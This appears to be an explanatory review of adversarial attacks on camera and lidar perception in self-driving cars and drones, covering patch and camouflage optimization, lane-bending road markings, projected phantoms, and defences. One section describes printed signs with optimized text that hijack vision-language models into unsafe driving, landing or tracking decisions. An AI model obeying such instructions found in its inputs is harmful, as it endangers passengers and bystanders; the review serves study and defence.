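# Adversarial attacks on perception in self-driving cars and drones: the attack families and how reviews classify them

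## Perception systems and the vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a neural network's input, surroundings or training that makes the network give a wrong output. Self-driving cars and drones depend on neural networks for perception, which means working out what is around the vehicle from camera images and lidar scans. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. Researchers have made these networks give wrong outputs by putting stickers on road signs and by aiming laser light at the sensors.

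Adversarial attacks are older than their use against vehicles. Researchers had found inputs that fooled spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently worked out how to compute such inputs for neural networks, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) trace the work on driving back to 2017 in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", security researchers' label for a review). The earliest paper they found concluded that such inputs were no cause for worry in object detection for autonomous vehicles. Two papers reported successful physical attacks the next year, and the review classifies 53 papers that had appeared by the end of 2021.

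### One obstacle, from sensor to brake

Most driving systems use a chain of modules to respond to events such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb ahead of the car. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on road vehicles, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out that each module relies on the output of the one before it, so an early error can affect how the car brakes.

A detection network turns the camera image into a list of detected objects. Each entry has a box marking the object's location in the image, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score such as 0.92. One-stage detectors such as YOLO locate and classify objects in a single network. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them. *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, by Chi, Msahli and colleagues, reports that the two-stage approach takes more computation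 but tends to be more accurate.

A lidar detector takes in a point cloud, a set of (x, y, z) coordinates with one point for each laser echo. It returns three-dimensional boxes around the objects it detects, each with a confidence score. The input data therefore include a pedestrian's distance, whereas a single camera image gives only the pedestrian's position within the image. Lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light.

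Tracking then links the boxes from successive frames into one moving object, and can keep track of the object through a frame in which the detector missed it. Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Planning combines that estimate with the car's position, which a localization module supplies, and chooses a trajectory, which in this case is to stop. Control turns the trajectory into commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

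Reviews divide the processing chain differently. Shen and colleagues treat prediction as a separate module, Chi and colleagues put it at the back end of perception, and Khan and colleagues put it inside planning. So an attack on prediction can count as an attack on perception in one review but not in another.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain of modules. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a single model that maps sensor inputs directly to control actions. In 2022, Shen and colleagues wrote that such designs were used only for demonstrations. This is no longer true, as Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues include Openpilot, a driver-assistance system in everyday use, among their end-to-end examples. A pure end-to-end design doesn't pass a list of boxes between modules, so a researcher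 has to measure an attack by its effect on steering or speed.

### Early and late fusion

Most cars with several kinds of sensor combine their data, which can be done at two points. Early fusion merges the data before detection. With a camera and a lidar, the system uses the sensors' known positions to project the lidar points onto the camera image, and one network processes the combined features. This lets the network learn from both sources together, but it takes a lot of computation and very precise calibration.

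Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and merges the results. In the usual matching rule, given by Khan and colleagues, the system projects the lidar's three-dimensional box into the camera image and computes its "intersection over union" with the camera's box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the system treats the boxes as one object. For example, two boxes 100 pixels square, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000. Their ratio is 0.67, which passes a threshold of 0.5. The designer must also decide how the system handles a box that only one sensor reports, and the success of an attacker who can fool only one sensor depends on that decision.

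### How a drone differs from a car

Cars and drones share the same general design of perception, localization, planning and control, but they rely on different parts of it. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review that covers both, explains that a car must determine which lane it is in. The car compares satellite positioning or sensor data with a high-definition map, and it tracks other road users to follow them and predict their movements.

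A drone usually flies where no such map exists. It estimates its own motion from an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, often together with visual odometry, which infers movement from how the camera image shifts between frames. It also has to stay in the air. In PX4, an open-source autopilot, an estimator combines sensor readings into the vehicle's current state, including its attitude (which way it is tilted), and controllers act on that state. Zhang and colleagues report that PX4's low-level control loop runs 400 times a second, while the controllers that follow the planned path run 100 to 250 times a second.

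Because of this difference, a false image in a car mostly corrupts the perception of other objects, while in a drone it can also corrupt the vehicle's estimate of its own movement. Khan and colleagues leave drones out of their review because the perception systems differ so much.

### A small change to an image

The classic adversarial example is an image with a change too slight for a person to notice. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, state the attacker's task as a constrained optimization. With the most common constraint written in, it reads:

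$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here x is the image, δ the perturbation and f the network. The loss L is a number that shrinks as the output approaches the label the attacker wants. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, ε = 8 means no value can change by more than 8. An attacker who accepts any wrong label maximizes the loss on the correct label instead.

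Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), gave a one-step approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss on the correct label. Every pixel then moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y_{\text{true}})\big)$$

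where J is the loss on the correct label. A made-up classifier with four pixels shows the arithmetic. It multiplies each brightness (from 0 to 1) by a weight, sums the results, adds 0.5 and reports "stop sign" if the score is above zero. The loss is the standard logistic one, and ε is 0.05.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Original brightness | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
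| Gradient of the loss | −0.85 | +1.28 | −0.43 | +0.85 |
| Change | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| New brightness | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The original score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.3, which is classified as a stop sign. The new score is 0.9 − 1.35 + 0.55 − 0.7 + 0.5 = −0.1, which is not. The score fell by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 values, so the sum has 270,000 terms and a far smaller ε is enough to change the result. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for this to work. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

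### What printing does to it

This attacker edits the numbers that enter the network, which someone standing beside a road cannot do. Shen and colleagues call this difference the system-to-AI gap. The simplest way to test it is to print an altered image and photograph the print.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone. They measured the "destruction rate", which is the share of images that the network classified correctly after printing and photographing, out of those that had fooled it in digital form. For the one-step method, the rate was only 12.5% at ε = 16 and 46.7% at ε = 4. A more refined method, which takes many small steps towards the least likely class, was much less robust to this process, with rates of 72.2% at ε = 16 and 90.3% at ε = 4.

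After the images were printed and photographed, the subtle changes mostly stopped working, while the crude ones often still worked. The subtle changes rely on exact relations between neighbouring pixel values, which are disturbed when printers get colours wrong, lenses and image sensors add distortions, or a slightly crooked crop shifts every pixel.

Two reviews from 2019 drew opposite lessons from this experiment by Kurakin and colleagues. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) stresses that a large portion of the images still fooled the classifier. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) stresses that they seemed to work only with the print right in front of the camera and little variation in light, distance or angle. The second lesson is more useful for a moving car, because the researchers worked indoors and pointed the phone roughly straight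 at the page.

Later work weakens the claim that small changes cannot survive printing and photographing. Xu and colleagues printed and photographed the image at each step of the optimization, computed the loss from the photograph, and then calculated the gradient as if printing and photographing had not changed the image. At ε = 4, the network classified none of the six photographed images correctly, compared with three of six for the same attack computed digitally. Without any attack, it classified five of the six correctly. A test of six images on paper provides little evidence about traffic, but it does show that an attacker can optimize against the effects of printing and photographing.

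Most physical attacks take the easier approach of dropping the limit on how much each pixel can change and confining the change to one region, which produces an adversarial patch. Chi and colleagues therefore define a physical attack by two differences from the classic case. The attacker alters the scene and is not restricted to changing pixels, and the outcome depends on how the whole perception system, including its sensors, responds.

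### When, with what knowledge, to what end

The attacks described so far are all evasion attacks, which mislead a trained model while it is in use. Poisoning attacks corrupt the model's training. Vassilev and colleagues single out the backdoor, a kind of poisoning in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the finished model to trigger an error. The attacker must control both the training data and the later input.

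Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or none, and at most can submit inputs and observe outputs. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, for instance knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Computing the gradient in the table above requires white-box access, which outsiders do not have for a commercial car. They can instead build the attack on a surrogate, a model of their own, and hope the attack transfers to the real target.

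*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses two terms for the attacker's aim. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, while an appearing attack makes it report a sign where the attacker chooses. The terms also fit other objects and sensors.

### From a wrong output to a wrong manoeuvre

A model-level result is a wrong output from the network, while a system-level result is wrong behaviour by the whole vehicle, which Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define as a deviation from the vehicle's functional or safety requirements. Results at the two levels can differ greatly.

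In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested published hiding attacks on stop signs. They filmed the signs from a range of distances, measured how often detectors found them, and fed those rates into a simulated car with its own tracking, planning and control. The best attack succeeded 71.2% of the time at the model level, but no attack made the car run a stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

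The tracker registered the attacked sign in time partly because of the distances at which detections were missed. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the detectors still found it in 90.4% of frames. The simulation dropped detections at random, so at that rate five misses in a row would happen about once in 120,000 tries.

The 71.2% is a plain average over nine distance bands, and beyond 20 metres that detector missed even the clean sign. The same average for the clean sign is a 66.4% miss rate, so the attack accounted for very little of the 71.2%. Zero violations is also not the most that attacks can achieve, since the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points when the team redesigned them around braking distance and the apparent size of the sign.

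Tests on production cars support this. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tried hiding attacks on four commercial models, in 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. Twenty-eight had no effect, although one published attack succeeded every time against a particular function. The team suggests that most attacks probably failed because the sign-recognition system remembers a detected sign's type and position until the car has driven past it.

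Such a memory makes it much harder to hide a sign than to make a false one appear. Suppose the car has ten chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently. A hiding attack must succeed all ten times, which has probability p¹⁰, while an appearing attack needs only one success, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. At p = 0.9, hiding works 35% of the time and appearing works practically 100% of the time. At p = 0.5, the figures are 0.1% and 99.9%.

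### Why anyone sorts attacks

A classification scheme is the set of categories a review uses to sort attacks. Vassilev and colleagues sort them by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They would classify a sticker that hides a stop sign, designed using a surrogate model, as black-box evasion at the deployment stage, aimed at violating the system's integrity. Khan and colleagues would classify the same sticker using categories that include the sensor (camera), the point of interference (the input) and the consequence (misdetection).

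NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning posted to one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, too many for anyone responsible for a vehicle to read. Its taxonomy is meant to provide a common language for standards and practice guides to build on, and the intended readers include people who govern AI systems as well as people who design them. A regulator can use the categories to decide what a test programme must cover. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues expect a taxonomy to show engineers where defences are most needed.

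Shen and colleagues found that more than 86% of the work they classified targeted perception and none targeted prediction or planning. An engineer might take the empty categories as a warning about untested modules, provided that the reviewers' search would have found any such attacks that existed.

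## Printed patches, painted marks and surface textures against cameras

An adversarial patch lets the attacker choose every colour inside one region of the scene but nothing outside it. A moving car's camera films the patch from changing distances and angles and in changing light, so the same print has to work in many images the attacker has never seen.

### The patch objective

Much of the method appears in two early papers. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked the recognition of road signs. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked the detection of people. In a notation that covers both, the attacker looks for the patch δ that solves

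$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T}\big[L\big(f(A(x,\delta,t))\big)\big]+\alpha\,\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)+\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta)$$

where

$$A(x,\delta,t)=(1-m_t)\odot x+m_t\odot t(\delta)$$

The second formula pastes the patch into a photograph x from a collection X and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. δ holds the colour of every pixel in the patch. The placement transform t, drawn at random from a set T, moves, turns, resizes and relights the patch. The mask m_t is 1 at the pixels that the transformed patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

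As before, f is the network and L is the loss that the attacker minimizes. To hide a person, the attacker can set L to the detector's highest confidence that the image contains an object. To make the network mistake one sign for another, the attacker uses an L that measures how far the output is from the desired label. For monocular depth estimation, in which a network judges distance from a single camera image, L could be minus the estimated distance to the car ahead, so minimizing it makes the car seem farther away. The rest of the objective can stay the same.

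NPS, the non-printability score, penalizes colours that a printer cannot produce. TV, total variation, penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The weights α and β set how much each penalty counts. Thys and colleagues compute the penalties as

$$\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)=\sum_{p\in\delta}\min_{c\in C}|p-c|,\qquad \mathrm{TV}(\delta)=\sum_{p\in\delta}\sqrt{h_p^2+v_p^2}$$

where p is a pixel's colour, C is the set of printable colours, and h_p and v_p are the differences in colour between that pixel and the next one across and the next one down. A patch in one printable colour scores zero on both. Eykholt and colleagues multiply the distances to all the printable colours instead of taking the smallest, and they limit the overall size of the change instead of its roughness. The product is a weaker guide for the optimizer. A pixel at a distance of 0.5 from each of 30 printable colours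 gets a penalty of 0.5³⁰, about one billionth, while the smallest-distance version gives 0.5.

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over randomly drawn photographs and transforms. Researchers call this technique "expectation over transformation". *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye et al., 2017) introduced it for both flat images and three-dimensional objects. Suppose patch A has a loss of 0.1 from straight ahead and 3.0 from the side, while patch B has a loss of 0.8 from both. An attacker who optimized only for the front view would keep A. Averaged over the two views, A has a loss of 1.55 and B has a loss of 0.8, so the attacker keeps B.

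Averaging over every possible view is impossible, so each step uses a random sample. Thys and colleagues ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians and pasted the current patch onto each person it found, with random rotation, scaling, noise, brightness and contrast. They measured how confidently the detector still reported people, computed how each pixel of the patch affected that confidence, and adjusted the pixels while leaving the network unchanged. Every operation between the patch and the loss must be differentiable, or no gradient reaches the patch.

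The choice of transformations T matters as much as averaging over them. Eykholt and colleagues argued that computer-generated transformations miss some physical effects, so they added photographs of real signs taken at different distances and angles and in different light.

### Road signs and pedestrians

Eykholt and colleagues tried to make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. They first optimized over the sign's whole surface, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels, to find where the classifier was most sensitive. They then placed a mask shaped like graffiti or abstract art over those areas and optimized again. They attacked two classifiers they had built themselves, one trained on American signs (91% accurate) and one trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in (95.7% accurate).

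The altered sign was photographed from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The abstract stickers made the American classifier label the sign as the chosen speed limit in all 15 photographs, and the German one in 12. The graffiti version worked in 10, and four of its five failures were at 5 feet. In video from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, the abstract stickers worked in 84.8% of the sampled frames for one classifier and 87.5% for the other.

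The researchers had cropped each of these pictures to the sign by hand. With a partly random crop, the attack's success rate averaged 70% for the American classifier and 60% for the German one. A car's software must find a sign before classifying it, and a reply soon appeared, titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). By December 2017, Eykholt's team had improved the attack enough to fool the YOLO detector. Later tests on commercial cars showed, however, that fooling a detector is often not enough to make a car miss a sign.

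Thys and colleagues attacked YOLOv2's detection of people, who differ in clothing, build and pose, whereas stop signs all look alike. YOLOv2 gives every candidate box an objectness score (how likely it is to contain any object) and a score for each class. They tried lowering the class score, the objectness score and the product of the two, and measured recall, the share of people the detector still found.

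| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Lowers the product of both scores | 39.31% |
| Lowers the objectness score | 26.46% |

The 100% follows from the test setup, because the same detector had drawn the reference boxes. The noise patch only covers part of the body, so optimization accounts for about 61 of the 74 points lost to the best patch. Attacking the class score tended to make the detector classify people as something else. One patch that lowered the product of the scores ended up looking like a teddy bear to both the detector and humans. Such a patch is less likely to work on a detector that has no teddy-bear class.

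The printed patch seemed to work well on video if the person held it in the right position, but the team did not measure its success rate. It transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, which has a completely different architecture. An attacker who must rely on a surrogate model would therefore need to guess the target model's design or, as the team suggests, optimize the patch against several designs at once.

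### Textures that cover a whole car

A flat patch on a car door can't fool a camera on the other side of the car. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) gives this as the reason for adversarial camouflage, a texture optimized over the whole surface of a three-dimensional object to work from many viewpoints.

Pasting no longer works, because the texture wraps around the bodywork and its appearance depends on where the camera stands. The attacker replaces the placement step with a renderer, a program that draws a three-dimensional model:

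$$A(x,\delta,t)=(1-m_t)\odot x+m_t\odot R(M,\delta,t)$$

Here M is a digital model of the car, δ is now its texture, t holds the camera position and lighting, and R(M, δ, t) is the rendered image of the car. In each round of optimization, the attacker renders the car from several positions and places it against a background. The 2025 camouflage paper takes its backgrounds from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The attacker then adds up the gradients from all the views and updates the texture.

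The renderer has to be differentiable, meaning that one can compute how each pixel of the rendered image responds to a change in the texture. Early attackers had no suitable differentiable renderer. According to *R-PGA* (2026), one group trained a neural network to approximate the rendering, and another used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the textures and keeps the best ones, and so needs no gradients. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) reports that such searches struggled to find the best texture. Most recent work uses differentiable renderers.

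Camouflage can cover many viewing angles with one texture, and *R-PGA* rates it above patches and clothing in practical value for that reason. However, it depends on the renderer's realism. If the rendered car lacks the shadows and reflections of the real one, the texture is optimized for an appearance the real car doesn't have. Much of the later work tries to make the rendering more realistic. One method from 2022 used a neural renderer to imitate shadows, and the two papers just named use physically based rendering, which simulates how light behaves, and relightable Gaussian splatting, which builds the scene from many small translucent blobs whose lighting can be changed. The attacker also needs a model of the particular car and has to repaint all of it, so camouflage is the more practical choice only if viewing angle matters more than effort.

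### Bending a lane

Attacks on lane keeping are meant to steer the car along the wrong path by changing the shape of the lane that the software detects, rather than by hiding an object. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, did this to Openpilot with grey patterns that resemble dirt on a repaired stretch of road. They kept the real lane markings visible and made the dirt darker than the markings, so a human driver would still see the correct lane.

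Fooling the steering software on a single camera frame has almost no effect. On the cars studied, the software can change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, so even a wildly wrong output moves a car at 45 miles per hour sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives. The attack has to succeed on consecutive frames, and each frame depends on how far the car has already turned.

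Sato and colleagues handled this by simulating the drive inside the optimization. They started from a recording of the road without the patch and converted each frame to a view from above, where they could place the patch accurately. Openpilot processed the altered frame and returned a steering angle. They then calculated the car's new position with a motion model, a set of equations that predicts a car's path from its speed and steering angle. They shifted and rotated the next frame to match that position and repeated the process to the end of the recording.

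They then needed a loss with a gradient, which the steering controller does not provide. The controller follows a desired path midway between the detected lane lines, so they used the slope of that path as a substitute. Increasing the slope at every point bends the path, and the controller steers the car along it.

They tested 40 recorded stretches of road, with attacks to the left and to the right on each. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common figure for a driver's average reaction time. Depending on how faint they made the dirt, between 97.5% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, in about 0.9 seconds on average. The comparison with simpler attacks tells more about why:

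| Success rate by length of the patched area | 12 m | 18 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-road patch | 66.25% | 82.50% | 100% |
| Patch optimized on one frame, with expectation over transformation | 0% | 8.75% | 50% |
| Solid white lines | 2.50% | 13.75% | 53.75% |

The single-frame attack used the same lane-bending loss. It failed more often because expectation over transformation treats the views as independent random draws, whereas on a road each view depends on the preceding steering error.

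All these rates come from recordings with the patch added digitally. Evidence for a physical attack comes from separate, partial tests. On a 1:12 scale paper road with a printed patch, Openpilot output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees, close to the attack's target of 23.4, and the effect persisted at 12 light levels. In a driving simulator, the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions. In a test on a real Toyota Camry, the team fed a recorded false lane directly into the software, and the car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs. Its collision warning sounded in five of them, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the team observed no automatic emergency braking. The team acknowledges that it did not test a full-size patch on a road with a moving car.

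Jing, Tang and colleagues, in *Too Good to Be Safe*, did put markings in front of a real car, a Tesla Model S. They examined its lane detection as a black box, observing the camera image that went in and the map of lane lines that came out. For each candidate marking x they computed

$$S(x)=\frac{V_{\text{lane}}(x)}{V_{\text{perturb}}(x)}$$

where V_lane adds up the strength of the false lane in the output and V_perturb adds up how much the marking brightens the image. A high score means that a faint mark creates a strong lane. Without gradients, they compared five trial-and-error search methods. The best was particle swarm optimization, in which a group of candidates share their results and move towards the best ones found so far.

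They then placed markings at a crossroads, where the real lane lines stop. In self-steering mode, at around 40 kilometres per hour, the car followed the false line 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane. They describe one filmed pass and give no success rate. They calculate that the swerve takes 0.918 seconds, less than a driver needs to react. That figure matches a car travelling at a constant 30 degrees from the first instant, so the real swerve probably took longer.

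White lines worked on the Tesla but mostly failed in the tests shown in the table above, and the roads explain much of the difference. Sato and colleagues drew their lines on roads with intact markings. Jing and colleagues chose a place without any, so a sensitive detector had only the false line to follow. Tesla confirmed the effect and replied that drivers must pay full attention in that mode, but mentioned no plan for a fix.

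### Steering a car without lane detection

An end-to-end model need not output a lane, so attacks on it target the steering angle. In *DeepBillboard*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) optimized the image on a roadside billboard against four networks that predict a steering angle from a camera image. The same billboard had to mislead the network in every frame as the car drove past, so their loss summed the steering errors over all frames. To keep the changes made for one frame from undoing those made for another, they changed only the pixels that mattered most for each frame.

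For the physical test, they pasted the result on a billboard, filmed it while driving past at 20 miles per hour, and ran the video through the networks. The average steering error ranged from 4.86 to 26.44 degrees. To judge what counts as dangerous, they estimated the car's sideways movement between two decisions as v · i · sin(α′ − α), where v is the speed, i is the time between decisions, and α′ − α is the steering error. At 40 miles per hour and 0.2 seconds between decisions, an error of 16.24 degrees moves the car one metre sideways.

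The formula assumes that the car instantly points in the wrong direction, but under the limit that Sato and colleagues describe, the steering could turn by only 5 degrees in 0.2 seconds. Since a human drove the car, the experiment also could not show whether the network would have recovered once the view began to change. The most resistant network was trained on images cropped to the road surface, and its average error in one scene was only 0.44 degrees.

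Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, tested attacks while the target model was driving, though only in the CARLA simulator. They painted plain black lines on the virtual road and varied the lines' position and angle. Each trial simulated 20 to 40 seconds of driving, and a grid search over two independent lines would have needed 12,960 trials. They instead used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial where an improvement looks most likely.

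Their choice of loss mattered more than they expected. If a car swerves 10 degrees left and then corrects by 10 degrees right, its steering angles sum to zero, while the absolute differences from the normal drive sum to 20. On right turns, 95.2% of the trials guided by absolute differences ended in a collision, compared with 9.5% of those guided by the plain sum. On a straight road, absolute differences led to collisions in only 7.5% of trials. These percentages are shares of the 600 patterns that the optimizer selected, so lines painted at random would cause far fewer collisions.

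They also tried to redirect the car onto another route without causing a crash or infraction, which is far harder. Lines made a car that should have turned right go straight in 25.9% of attempts and turn left in 1.4%. The lines never made a car that should have gone straight turn left.

### Signs that give instructions

Some newer designs put a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text, between the camera and the controls. Such a model can read text in the camera image, so an attacker can give it instructions on a printed sign. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs on three tasks in *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"). In the driving task, a system called DriveLM asks the model a series of questions about the scene, then asks it for an action. In one drone task, the model picks a rooftop for an emergency landing. In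 the other, it helps a tracker called CloudTrack identify a police car.

Whether a sign works can depend on its colours. In one scene with pedestrians crossing, the driving system still decided to stop when shown the word "Proceed", but drove on when the same word appeared in slightly different colours. Burbano and colleagues therefore optimized both wording and appearance. They had a second language model propose short phrases, tested each phrase on several images, and fed the results back to that model. They then searched over phrases and colours, keeping the best combinations and sampling more like them. They needed no access to the victim model's internals, but assumed that the attacker knows the operator's standing instructions to the model.

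They tested the signs on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5, a smaller model with downloadable weights. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's desired answer on images not used in the optimization.

| Task | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, attack | InternVL2.5, no attack | InternVL2.5, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
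| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL2.5 often gave the wrong answer without any attack, so in the driving task the sign added only about 18 points. GPT-4o was more reliable but easier to hijack, which the researchers attribute to its better reading. Both models date from 2024, and the rates may differ for current models.

The signs' wording mattered more than their appearance. Signs with a poorly chosen phrase hijacked GPT-4o in only 6.3% of landing images and none of the tracking images, even with optimized colours. Signs with good phrases in plain colours succeeded in 25.5% of landing images and 86.5% of tracking images, and optimizing both phrase and colours raised these rates to 72.75% and 92%. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so passers-by might not understand an instruction that the model follows.

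The landing task also shows that optimizing a sign over many images helps it work on new ones. A sign made for one known image succeeded 84.35% of the time on that image and 48.44% on new ones. A sign made for many images at once succeeded 72.75% of the time on those images and 71.38% on new ones.

In a simulated flight, a drone that had always chosen the safe roof landed on the dangerous one in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign reading "Safe to land". The same study also used printed signs to test a small robot car with another robot in its path. Given photographs from the car's camera, GPT-4o gave the command to drive on in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the robot ahead, and 92.5% with a sign beside it. GPT-4o wrote in one explanation that moving forward could cause a collision, but then concluded from the sign that it was safe to proceed.

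### Defences

Keeping the network secret gives some protection, because an attack built on a surrogate often works less well on the real target. The pedestrian patch did poorly on a different kind of detector. Dirty-road patches transferred 63% of the time on average among three versions of Openpilot's lane network that differed greatly in design. Secrecy protects less against printed instructions, since Burbano and colleagues needed only to send images to the model and read its answers.

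Filtering the camera image takes little computation and needs no retraining. Sato and colleagues tried five filters against their patches, including JPEG compression, added noise and blurring. Each could weaken the attack, but only at settings that also made the car leave its lane in normal driving. At settings that did not disrupt normal driving, the attack still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. The team suspects that such filters work mainly against faint pixel changes and that a visible patch of dirt survives them.

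Other defences look for the patch itself. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) cites several for object detectors. Segment and Complete locates and removes the patch, while PatchZero blanks it out. DetectorGuard offers a mathematical guarantee against localized patches that hide objects. The guarantee does not cover camouflage spread over a whole car or patches that make a false object appear.

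Developers had mostly tested such defences under different conditions, so their results were hard to compare. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 11 of them on the same benchmark, using 13 attacks, 11 detectors and 94,000 images. Average precision on the attacked object, a standard score for how reliably a detector finds something, was a better guide to how well a defence protects than how accurately it finds the patch. Patch-finding accuracy was a poor guide, which makes sense because a defence can find a patch on a pedestrian's chest, blank it out and still leave too little of the pedestrian to detect. Training existing defences on the benchmark's more varied patches improved average precision by 15.09%.

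In the same benchmark, adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the defence, could substantially bypass existing defences. The attacker replaces f(A) in the patch objective with f(D(A)), where D is the defence, and optimizes as before. A defence's success rate against attackers who do not know about it is therefore an upper limit on the protection it gives. Defences with complex or random components held up relatively well, as did those that rely on properties common to all patches. Randomness plausibly helps because the attacker must then average over the defence's behaviour as well as over the views.

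For lane keeping, Jing and colleagues propose rejecting lane lines that are much smaller than real ones or that turn too sharply, and checking the result against other sensors. They did not test these proposals. A size check would catch their own markings but not the dirty-road patches, which add no lines but make the real ones appear to bend. A check for implausible turns is more likely to catch both.

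Printed instructions are harder to filter because some of them are genuine. A car that ignored all text would also ignore a road worker's handwritten sign. Requiring proof of identity works only when trusted sources can be identified in advance, which is impossible on a public street. Burbano and colleagues suggest research into filters and further training, and argue that the vehicle must also assess whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task. In the robot-car example, GPT-4o had identified the danger of a collision but did not give it more weight than the sign.

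## Light, sound and electromagnetic interference against cameras

An attacker can change what a camera records without attaching anything to a sign, a car or the road. Researchers have done so by casting light on the scene, shining light into the lens, and disturbing the camera's sensors and circuits. Unlike a sticker, such an attack can start when a particular car approaches and stop once it has passed, but the attacker needs working equipment within range at the right moment.

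### Projected people and road signs

Camera-based detectors match shapes, outlines and colours, which are much the same in a picture of a pedestrian as in a real one. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested this on two commercial driver-assistance systems (ADAS), the Tesla Model X's and the Mobileye 630. They call a projected or displayed object a phantom.

On a closed road, researchers projected an image of a pedestrian onto the ground ahead of a Tesla with its cruise control set at 18 miles per hour. The car detected an obstacle and braked to 14. In *Demo* (2021), the same team inserted a stop sign into half a second of an advertisement and played it on a television that stood in for a digital billboard. The Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road.

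The car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance. Nassi and colleagues conclude that its software relied on the camera when the sensors disagreed. The projected pedestrian is better evidence for this than the television, which is a solid object that the distance sensors could have detected.

Each road test was a single demonstration, and the team measured a success rate only for phantom stop signs shown on a screen two metres in front of the car. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. Daylight is the main limit on projection because it washes out the contrast. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, note that earlier attacks with projected light worked only in certain conditions, such as at night. *MobilBye* (2019) had proposed using a drone to attack a Mobileye unit remotely, but in the Tesla test the team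 kept the projector on the ground because of local flight rules.

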